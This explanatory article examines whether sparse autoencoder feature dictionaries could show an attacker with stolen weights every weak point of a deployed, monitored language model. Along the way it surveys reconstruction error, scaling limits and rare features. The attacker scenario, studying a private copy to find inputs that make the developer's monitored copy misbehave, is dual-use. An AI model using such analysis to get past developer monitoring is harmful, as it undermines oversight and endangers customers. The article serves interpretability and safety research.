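# Can an attacker trust a sparse autoencoder dictionary to find every weak point in a model?

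## What a feature dictionary is, and what it would take to find every weak point

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The larger model's activity at any moment is a long row of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites that row as a small set of active entries from a list of thousands or millions, called its dictionary. Many of the entries respond to something a person can name, such as DNA sequences or legal terms.

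The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies how neural networks produce their outputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted a dictionary from a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind most language models. Within a year, developers were building dictionaries for full-size commercial models.

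Developers train their models to refuse some requests and avoid some kinds of conduct, but the training has gaps. A weak point is a kind of input on which a model behaves in a way its developer tried to prevent. An attacker would like to find weak points by reading a feature dictionary, which is a list of what the model represents. The developer would like to do the same, to fix them first. How many weak points either of them finds this way depends on what the dictionary leaves out.

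### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, each activation has 512 numbers.

A feature is a property that the model itself represents: that the text is in Arabic, say, or that the current word is a surname. Most work on SAEs assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation as a sum:

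$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. In the standard illustration, which predates today's language models, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

Researchers disagree about how much of a model follows this pattern. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) separate a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, from a strong version, that all of them do. The weak version has a good deal of support, but the strong version is false for at least some models, according to work they cite. An SAE looks only for directions, so if some concepts don't have them, a list of weaknesses built from an SAE may be incomplete.

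A space of 512 dimensions holds only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that models store information about people with modest public profiles, who presumably come up in fewer than one token in a million. They propose that models fit these features in through superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. They showed this in tiny networks that had to pass artificial features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. When five features were active all the time, a network with two dimensions kept only the two most important. Once the features were active only rarely, networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions.

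Superposition is useful only when features seldom occur together, because features active at the same time can be misread. Take five feature directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, reading along each direction gives 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the active feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the subtraction removes, while the direction between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and stays above zero. The readout then shows one absent feature and misses both active ones. The method for undoing superposition therefore searches for explanations with few active parts.

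Cammarata disputes this picture in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread its classic evidence. That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer seemed to mix concepts arbitrarily. He blames architectural problems and weak tools, and reports that ordinary design improvements make 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, though he offers the whole argument as a working hypothesis. If he is right, someone with the weights could study neurons directly instead of using an SAE, but they would still have to work out how the neurons they understand relate to the model's behaviour.

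### The autoencoder, its variants, and probes

For an activation $x$, a typical SAE computes

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder (first line) subtracts a learned offset from the activation, measures how far the result points along each row of $W_{enc}$, adds a bias, and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets most of the results to zero. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in $z$ are the strengths of the latents. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, and researchers use the separate word because an entry may or may not match a feature of the model. The decoder (second line) multiplies each latent's strength by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, adds everything up and restores the offset. The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training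 lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

where $S(z)$ grows as more latents become active and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction the SAE gives up for sparsity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a slightly simpler form, with a single matrix for encoder and decoder and no decoder offset. Their $S(z)$ was the sum of the latent strengths, known as an L1 penalty. They also fixed the length of every direction, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, with no gain in sparsity.

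The number of latents is the dictionary's width, and it is usually many times the length of the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a factor of 32, which gives 73,728 latents for one layer of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. The average number of latents active on a token is L0. They tried values from 80 to 320, so somewhere between one latent in 900 and one in 230 was active at a time. Explained variance measures how good the reconstruction is:

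$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means no better than guessing the average activation every time.

The main variants differ in how they keep $z$ sparse. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe most of them as rules for sharing out a limited number of active latents:

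- L1 SAEs penalise the total strength of the latents, which also shrinks the ones that stay on.
- TopK SAEs keep the k strongest latents on each token and zero the rest.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply that budget to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and zero it whenever it falls below.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activation by itself, which pushes general concepts into the small ones.

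The loss rewards an SAE for reconstructing the activation with few latents. It has no term for finding the model's own features or for safety, but researchers hope that finding those features is the most efficient way to reconstruct the activation. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, giving each SAE the right width and L0. All four designs they tried reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%.

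Probes are the older way of reading activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier, $p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$, trained on labelled examples, such as activations from harmful and harmless requests. A sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only a few inputs; with an SAE, those inputs are a few latents of $z$ instead of the full activation. Training either probe requires knowing in advance what to look for and having examples of it. An SAE needs no labels, so it appeals to anyone who hopes to find weaknesses that nobody has thought of yet.

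### A stolen copy of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting the weights of the most advanced models. It concluded that once an attacker has the weights, abusing the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". The attacker needs computing power to run the model, which cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens at the time. They also need to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked.

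So a thief who only wants to use a model without supervision has little use for a list of its weak points. A dictionary matters more to someone who wants to attack the copy that the developer is still running. That copy may have access to customers' data and to tools, and the developer monitors it. The attacker studies a private copy, where nobody logs the attempts and every activation is visible, and hopes to learn which kinds of input would make the deployed model misbehave.

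Developers have their own dictionaries. In 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. An attacker can download public suites of dictionaries for open models, whose weights are also public. The largest suite is probably Gemma Scope 2. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Download pages such as Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* include the few lines of code needed to load an SAE.

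A dictionary describes only the model and layer it came from, though. Someone who stole a proprietary model couldn't use Gemma Scope 2 on it, and would have to steal the developer's dictionary as well or train a new one. The resources needed to train dictionaries vary enormously. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single graphics processor for each of their SAEs, on one layer of a small model. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce Gemma Scope 2. Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, so covering every layer of a large model probably takes a lot of computation compared with training the model. With an open model, attacker and defender can start from the same public files without stealing or training anything.

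### Four conditions for finding a weak point

Suppose the deployed model has a weak point and the attacker has a dictionary for that model. The attacker can use the dictionary to find the weak point only if four conditions hold.

For a dictionary to reveal a weak point, some latent has to cover it. Sharkey and colleagues write that, more often than not, no small set of latents exists for a concept that a user needs. A weak point also may not involve a feature at all. If a model complies with a harmful request because it fails to recognise the request as harmful, a dictionary of what the model represents will have no entry for what it failed to represent. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, written by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, makes a related point with an example from chess. A network can play legal knight moves because a collection of circuits and rules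 of thumb adds up to that behaviour, without any feature for how knights move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit, and a disposition to misbehave could be tacit in the same sense.

The latent also has to fire when it should. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them; other latents fire on those in "I'll" and "don't". A general latent can also fail to fire because a more specific one fires instead, a failure known as feature absorption. So an attacker who checks a suspicious input against the dictionary can't conclude that a feature is absent just because its latent doesn't fire.

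The label also has to describe the latent accurately. Millions of latents are too many to read through by hand, so another language model usually writes a short description of each one from samples of text that activate it. That works best for latents that track something visible in the text. A counterexample from the strong-feature essay is a loop counter in a computer program. It has a definite job, but the job makes sense only to someone who knows the program, and a list of the inputs that trigger it would explain very little.

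Last, the latent has to bear on what the model does. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in May 2024, describes latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for unsafe code, deception, power seeking and dangerous information, but adds that their mere existence should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. A model that can recognise a lie in a novel needs some representation of lying. Lamsiyah and colleagues use sentiment to illustrate the distinction. A latent might predict a text's sentiment, help someone steer the model's sentiment, or carry the model's own judgement of sentiment, and each claim needs its own test. A deployed product may also include filters outside the weights, and the dictionary holds no information about those.

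If each of the four conditions held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the dictionary would lead an attacker to a given weak point about 66% of the time, because the probabilities multiply.

### One weak point, or all of them

Finding every weak point in a model is much harder than finding one. Suppose a model has 50 weak points, and an attacker using the dictionary has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one, but only a one in $10^{50}$ chance of finding all 50. Even if the chance of finding each one were 99%, the chance of finding them all would be only about 61%.

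Assuming independence overstates the first figure and understates the second, because a dictionary that lacks one rare concept probably lacks others like it. In the extreme case, where the dictionary leads to all 50 weak points or to none, both chances are 10%. But the chance of finding them all can never be higher than the chance of finding the hardest one. An attacker also can't tell from the dictionary that the search is over, since nobody has a list of a large model's true features to compare it with.

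An attacker may need only one weak point, but defenders have hoped to find them all. Their approach, called enumerative safety, is to list every feature in a model and check the list, which would give them grounds for saying that the model will never do certain things. Elhage and colleagues set out the case for this in 2022. A complete list would let defenders make claims about what no feature in the model does, and it would also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that none of a model's deception features takes part in certain circuits, the chains of computation that lead to an action. They did not expect to show that a model has no deception features, since a model of the world has to represent unpleasant things. To be useful, the claim about circuits has to hold on unfamiliar inputs as well as on the kind used to build the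 list.

An attacker would need this same completeness to trust a dictionary to show every weak point, and making the dictionary bigger does not guarantee it. The strong-feature essay gives the example of a model that represents coloured shapes using three colour features and three shape features. A large enough SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and miss the six features the model actually uses. At the extreme, an SAE could give every training example its own latent, which would reproduce the data without explaining the model.

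The developers who did most to build these dictionaries have since shifted to other work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could make measurable progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. That work includes monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, which can be useful without a complete list of features.

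## What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary describes only the part of an activation that its SAE rebuilds. The remainder is the reconstruction error:

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

Researchers also call the reconstruction error $e$ dark matter. It remains in the model's activations, so later layers can use it, but no latent represents it. Someone with the weights and the dictionary can compute $e$ exactly for any token, but the result is another long vector of unlabeled numbers, like the activations they trained the SAE to interpret.

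### Measuring the error

Most papers report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus the explained variance. An SAE with an explained variance of 0.8 has an FVU of 0.2.

A low FVU doesn't show that the model can do without the missing part. To test that, researchers run the model on ordinary text, swap $x$ for $\hat{x}$ at one layer, and see how much worse the model then predicts the next token. They score predictions by cross-entropy (CE), the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cost of the swap is

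$$\Delta CE = CE_{\hat{x}} - CE_{x}$$

in units called nats. At a cost of 0.1 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than before.

Papers often convert this cost into a score called loss recovered, which compares the SAE with the crude alternative of setting the activation to zero. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives the formula, following a benchmark called SAEBench:

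$$LR = \frac{CE_{zero} - CE_{\hat{x}}}{CE_{zero} - CE_{x}}$$

This score makes SAEs look better than they are, because it compares them with zeroing a whole layer, which wrecks the model. If zeroing adds 10 nats to the loss, an SAE that adds 0.2 nats recovers 98% of the loss. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected to the score for this reason in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which presented OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. That dictionary recovered 98.2%. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction swapped in, and found that it was 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* adds that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might require billions or trillions of features.

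*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts an early worry that SAE errors do more damage than their size would suggest. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction hurt predictions more than a random change of the same size did. The difference disappeared in later experiments that compared SAE errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. So the errors are probably about as harmful as other realistic changes of their size, and purely random changes are unusually harmless.

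### A floor under the scaling curve

If the error consisted only of features that the SAE hadn't got round to learning, a wide enough dictionary would remove it. Gao and colleagues tested how far width helps by training TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design. Their fitted curve for GPT-4 has the form

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

where $n$ is the width, $k$ is the number of active latents and $L$ is the FVU. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, at a rate set by $\alpha(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$. The second term, $B(k) = \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$, doesn't depend on width at all.

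With 128 active latents, these constants give an FVU of about 0.23 at 16 million latents, 0.20 at a billion and 0.18 at a trillion. The floor is 0.177, so roughly three quarters of the error at 16 million latents would remain however many latents were added. The rest shrinks slowly. With 50 active latents, $\alpha$ is 0.18, so halving the reducible error takes about 46 times as many latents. A trillion latents is far outside the range anyone has tested, and Gao and colleagues warn that the law holds only when $k$ is small compared with the length of the activation.

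$B$ is also a constant in a fitted curve, and it can't be a hard limit, since an SAE with enough latents could give every activation its own latent. Gao and colleagues didn't expect to need a constant, but the curve fitted much worse without one. They guessed that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of them close to noise. To support this, they trained SAEs on random noise with 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small. The error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, against about 0.26 for GPT-2 small's real activations.

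### Splitting the error into parts

Engels and colleagues looked for patterns in the reconstruction error. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and ran them through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models with public dictionaries. They dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 of these to fit linear maps from the activation $x$ to properties of its error, and tested the maps on the other 97,000.

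The size of the error was very predictable from a single direction in activation space. For most SAEs, this direction explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared length of $e$, though results were weaker in the first and last few layers. A matrix $M$ that predicted the whole error vector from $x$ explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in $e$, depending on the SAE. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or how well the model was predicting, were generally much worse at predicting the error's size.

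A linear map can predict the error from $x$ if the SAE lacks latents for some features. If the directions of those features are nearly orthogonal to the ones the SAE has learned, the error largely preserves the part of the activation along the missing directions, and projecting $x$ onto them recovers it. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain this. The Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, but if $M$ were only restoring the lost length, the predicted error would point in the same direction as $x$, with a cosine of 1 between them. The measured cosine was about 0.5.

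The map can't predict all of the error. What remains after adding its guess to the reconstruction is

$$FVU_{nonlinear} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Mx)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that the sum reproduces. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, this quantity stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries got wider. Wider dictionaries had less total error, but nearly all of the reduction came from the part that a linear map could predict. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

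Larger SAEs failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's per-token errors by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well. If a small SAE reconstructs a passage badly, a larger one probably will too.

Engels and colleagues fitted a curve with a constant, like Gao's, to the SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They then divided the error into three parts:

- Absent features make up the part that shrinks as the SAE gains latents.
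- Linear error is predictable from $x$ by a linear map, but the curve implies that it would remain even in an extremely wide SAE.
- Nonlinear error is the part that no linear map from $x$ predicts, and it stays flat as width grows.

To explain the split, they suppose that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. If the SAE has learned the $m$ most common features, with slightly wrong strengths $\hat{a}_j$ and directions $\hat{f}_j$, the error is

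$$e = \sum_{j>m} a_j f_j + \text{Dense}(x) + \sum_{j \le m} \left(a_j f_j - \hat{a}_j \hat{f}_j\right)$$

The first sum represents the features missing from the dictionary. The last sum is the error the SAE introduces when it reconstructs features that are in its dictionary. A linear map should have trouble predicting this error, because an SAE is a nonlinear function of $x$. On this account, the linearly predictable error comes mostly from missing features and dense components, and the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error.

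Several experiments test whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error really differ. One uses the size of each part. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular features that are each either off or on at a fixed strength $s_j$, its dot product with $\sum_j s_j f_j$ equals its squared length, so the size of a vector made of sparse features should be easy to predict from $x$. The linear part's size was easier to predict than the nonlinear part's. New SAEs also fit the linear part better, leaving 54% of its variance unexplained compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and the latents from the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are small. When Engels and colleagues restored either part to the running model, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part also affects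 the predictions.

They also tested the method on artificial data where they knew the answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were the original activations, hid some latents, and added known amounts of noise. The estimate of dense material correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. But the method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions. The method depends on real models' features being arranged somewhat like an SAE's latents, which is plausible but hard to check.

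### Why some of the error persists

The most obvious candidate for what an SAE leaves out is part of a feature that isn't a single direction. Researchers have found models that represent cyclic concepts as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Suppose a model represents the days of the week this way, with points that can also fall between days. An SAE with eight latents spaced evenly around the circle has directions 45 degrees apart. If only one latent may be active, a point halfway between two latents is 22.5 degrees from each, and the SAE misses $\sin^2(22.5°)$, or 15%, of its squared length. With 24 latents, that falls to 1.7%. Two active latents could reconstruct any point on the circle perfectly, but the SAE has to keep the number of active latents low.

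A wide SAE can reduce its loss by covering one circle with dozens of narrow latents, which is called tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how tiling could affect a large dictionary. (A manifold here is a smooth curved shape, such as a circle or the surface of a ball.) They treat SAE training as allocating latents among features, where each feature occurs with some frequency and each extra latent reduces the loss on its feature. If every feature is a single direction, one latent each is enough, and $N$ latents find $N$ features. Suppose instead that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with the $n$ latents assigned to it, and that feature frequencies fall off as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows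 only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, ten times as many latents would find about six times as many features.

A single common manifold can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold and every other feature was a single direction. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents tiled the manifold. Michaud and colleagues don't claim that this happens in real models, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or manifold shapes. When they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped adding latents early. If real features vary this way, tiling may be a minor problem.

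The error depends on the surface's number of dimensions as well as its shape. If only one latent may be active at a time, the error on a curved surface with $d$ dimensions falls roughly as $n^{-2/d}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so halving the error takes 32 times as many latents when $d$ is 10. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) looked for effects like this in 844 public SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It found that the benefit of extra width varies a lot from layer to layer, which Gao's curve could not show because it came from one layer. In the 9B model, a measure of the activations' curvature accounted for 93% of that variation.

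Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues separated them by training SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions mostly determined how fast error fell with width, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. This makes sense if a few active latents can only produce flat pieces, since a flat piece that touches a curved surface at one point moves away from it elsewhere. The evidence that some error would remain at any width is weaker for real models. The researchers could estimate this minimum error at only six layers, where it was higher with more curvature and more dimensions, and they leave open whether it would persist at unlimited width.

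If a signal spreads evenly over many dimensions, an SAE limited to a few active latents can reproduce only a little of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves this for TopK SAEs with perpendicular latents. With $K$ active latents and $d$ dimensions, the share captured is at most about $K \log d / d$, which goes to zero as $d$ grows. The same SAE still recovers a simple cue that lies along one direction. A dictionary can therefore contain a clean latent for a telltale word but capture very little of the diffuse computation around it.

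Some features are also active much of the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls latents "dense" if they fire on more than 10% of tokens, and argues in its title that they are genuine features. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once, so each dense latent that fires leaves fewer places for the others.

The encoder could also add error by choosing the wrong latents from a good dictionary. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more powerful alternative, sparse optimization, which searches for the best combination of latents separately for each activation. In theory, it needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the number of features active at once, while a single linear map that handles every combination needs nearly the square of that number. Engels and colleagues tried such a search on the Gemma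 dictionaries, keeping the same latents and the same number of active ones. Total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. A better encoder is therefore useful, but the encoder's mistakes don't explain the error floor.

The reconstruction error also depends on the dictionary's training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Google's general-purpose dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialised dictionaries left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. The general-purpose ones left linear structure that an SAE could have learned. For someone interested in one subject, narrower training data may therefore help more than a wider dictionary, but only if they already know which subject to choose.

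### Massive activations and misleading scores

All of these measurements depend on what counts as variance. Language models produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, in a few dimensions and at a few token positions, often the first. These values attract attention from later tokens and can be mostly independent of the text's content. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along one direction, the first principal component.

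An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, and its score benefits. If $w$ is the direction's share of the variance, then

$$FVU_{total} = w\,FVU_{first} + (1-w)\,FVU_{content}$$

where $FVU_{first}$ is the error along the direction and $FVU_{content}$ is the error everywhere else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 99.89%, so everything else supplies only 0.11% of the variance. The SAE left a third of that 0.11% unexplained and still scored 99.96% for explained variance. Delisle and Tan got these results from their own TopK SAEs with 64 active latents:

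| Model | Variance along the first component | Unexplained, all variance | Unexplained outside the first component | Rise in prediction loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
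| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Gemma-2-9B has the worst score on total variance but the smallest rise in prediction loss, so the total variance score is a poor guide even for ranking SAEs. These dictionaries were only four times as wide as the activations, and a bigger one would do better. They still did better than standard principal component analysis, which left between 34% and 74% of the content variance unexplained with the same number of coefficients.

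This affects some public dictionaries more than others. For Gemma Scope 2, error outside the first component was typically 2.1 times the total error. For Qwen Scope, a suite for Qwen models, the ratio was about 99, but it fell to about 1.03 after Delisle and Tan removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. The older Gemma Scope and Llama Scope suites had ratios of 1.02 to 1.05, so the results of Engels and colleagues are probably unaffected. Gao's floor is probably unaffected too, because OpenAI rescales every activation to the same length before training. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 10.9 on raw activations and 1.03 on rescaled ones.

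Massive activations also make the SAE worse. In the three models that Delisle and Tan checked, about 63 of the 64 active latents on tokens with massive activations went to rebuilding a single direction. To counter this, they subtract that direction before training and add it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the content error from 33.0% to 21.8% and reduced the rise in prediction loss by 44%. In the other models, the content error fell by less than 5%, so most of their error has some other cause.

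### Searching with part of the activation missing

If a weak point depends on something in the reconstruction error, the dictionary has no entry for it, so neither an attacker nor a defender will find a label or examples there. The error could contain anything the model represents, such as whether a request is harmful. High explained variance does little to rule this out, because a feature that appears on one token in a million contributes almost nothing to an average over all tokens.

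Either of them can still see where the error is large. The trouble is that a large error may have an innocent cause, such as a circular feature that the SAE approximates badly, so it doesn't point to a weakness. Experiments on individual latents don't look inside the error either. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that anyone who edits a latent keep the original error in place:

$$x' = x + W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

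where $z'$ contains the edited strengths. Otherwise the experiment mixes the effect of the edit with the damage from losing $e$. That is good practice, but it means that the model in the experiment is still running partly on material that the dictionary doesn't describe.

A wider dictionary will expose some absent features, but its new latents may also go to tiling. It will reduce nonlinear error only slightly if the pattern in Gemma's middle layers holds elsewhere. In Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2, doubling the width reduced the content error from 14.9% to 13.1%, while doubling the number of active latents reduced it to 11.3%. However, Gao and colleagues found that latents become harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens when more of them are active. Going from 16 million latents to a billion on GPT-4 would lower the unexplained variance only from 23% to 20%, according to Gao's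 fitted curve.

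## Why rare concepts get no entry

Some of the reconstruction error comes from features that the dictionary lacks, and these tend to be rare. Training favours common features because they account for most of the error that an SAE can remove. A concept that comes up once in ten million tokens may get no latent, even if the model represents it as a clean direction.

### What a latent is worth to the loss

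Suppose feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, with strength $a_i$, and its direction is nearly at right angles to the others active at the time. If the SAE has no latent for it, the reconstruction misses $a_i f_i$ on each of those tokens, which adds about $a_i^2$ to the squared error. A latent that captured the feature perfectly would therefore lower the average loss by roughly

$$\Delta_i \approx p_i\,\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$$

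where the average covers only the tokens on which the feature is active. (The sparsity penalty takes back part of this gain.)

Suppose two features both have strength 1, but one is active on 1 token in 100 and the other on 1 token in 10 million. A latent for the first lowers the loss by 0.01, and a latent for the second lowers it by 0.0000001, so the first reduction is 100,000 times as large. The rare feature would have to be about 316 times as strong for its latent to lower the loss by the same amount.

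A latent can also lower the loss more by slightly improving the reconstruction of a common feature than by representing the rare one. If a second latent for the common feature removed an error equal to 1% of that feature's squared strength, it would lower the loss by 0.0001, which is 1,000 times the reduction from a latent for the rare feature. The same trade-off causes the tiling of curved features.

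Explained variance barely falls when an SAE misses a rare feature. Suppose 20 features of strength 1 are active on an average token, so that the total variance is about 20. Leaving out a feature that is active on one token in 100 lowers explained variance by 0.0005, and leaving out one that is active on one token in 10 million lowers it by 0.000000005. Missing a million features as rare as the second one would lower explained variance by only 0.005, say from 0.800 to 0.795.

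### Experiments with known features

An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows rare concepts being left out of the dictionary. They hid 3,200 known features in artificial data, where each sample was a sum of about 20 active features in a space of 100 dimensions. The most common feature appeared in about 1 sample in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. The TopK design recovered 43% of the features, while the other designs recovered 7 to 9%.

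Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more features of middling frequency but missed some of the most common ones. Explained variance was still a respectable 0.71 because the most frequent 9% of features supply nearly 60% of the variance, while the rarest half supply only about 0.7%.

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka lose the rare features first when frequencies are uneven, but they can also fail when no feature is rare. Korznikov and colleagues ran a version in which every feature was active on 1 sample in 160. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.8). JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on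 active latents in every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

These percentages may not carry over to language models. The features in this data are independent, whereas real concepts occur together and nest inside each other. The data also has 20 features active in only 100 dimensions, so they overlap a lot. Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with partly random dictionaries there.

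Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies, so a feature for golden retrievers, for example, could be active only when the feature for dogs is. They gave their SAEs 4,096 latents, arguing that dictionaries for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. They then scored how well each latent detected its best-matching feature using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97.

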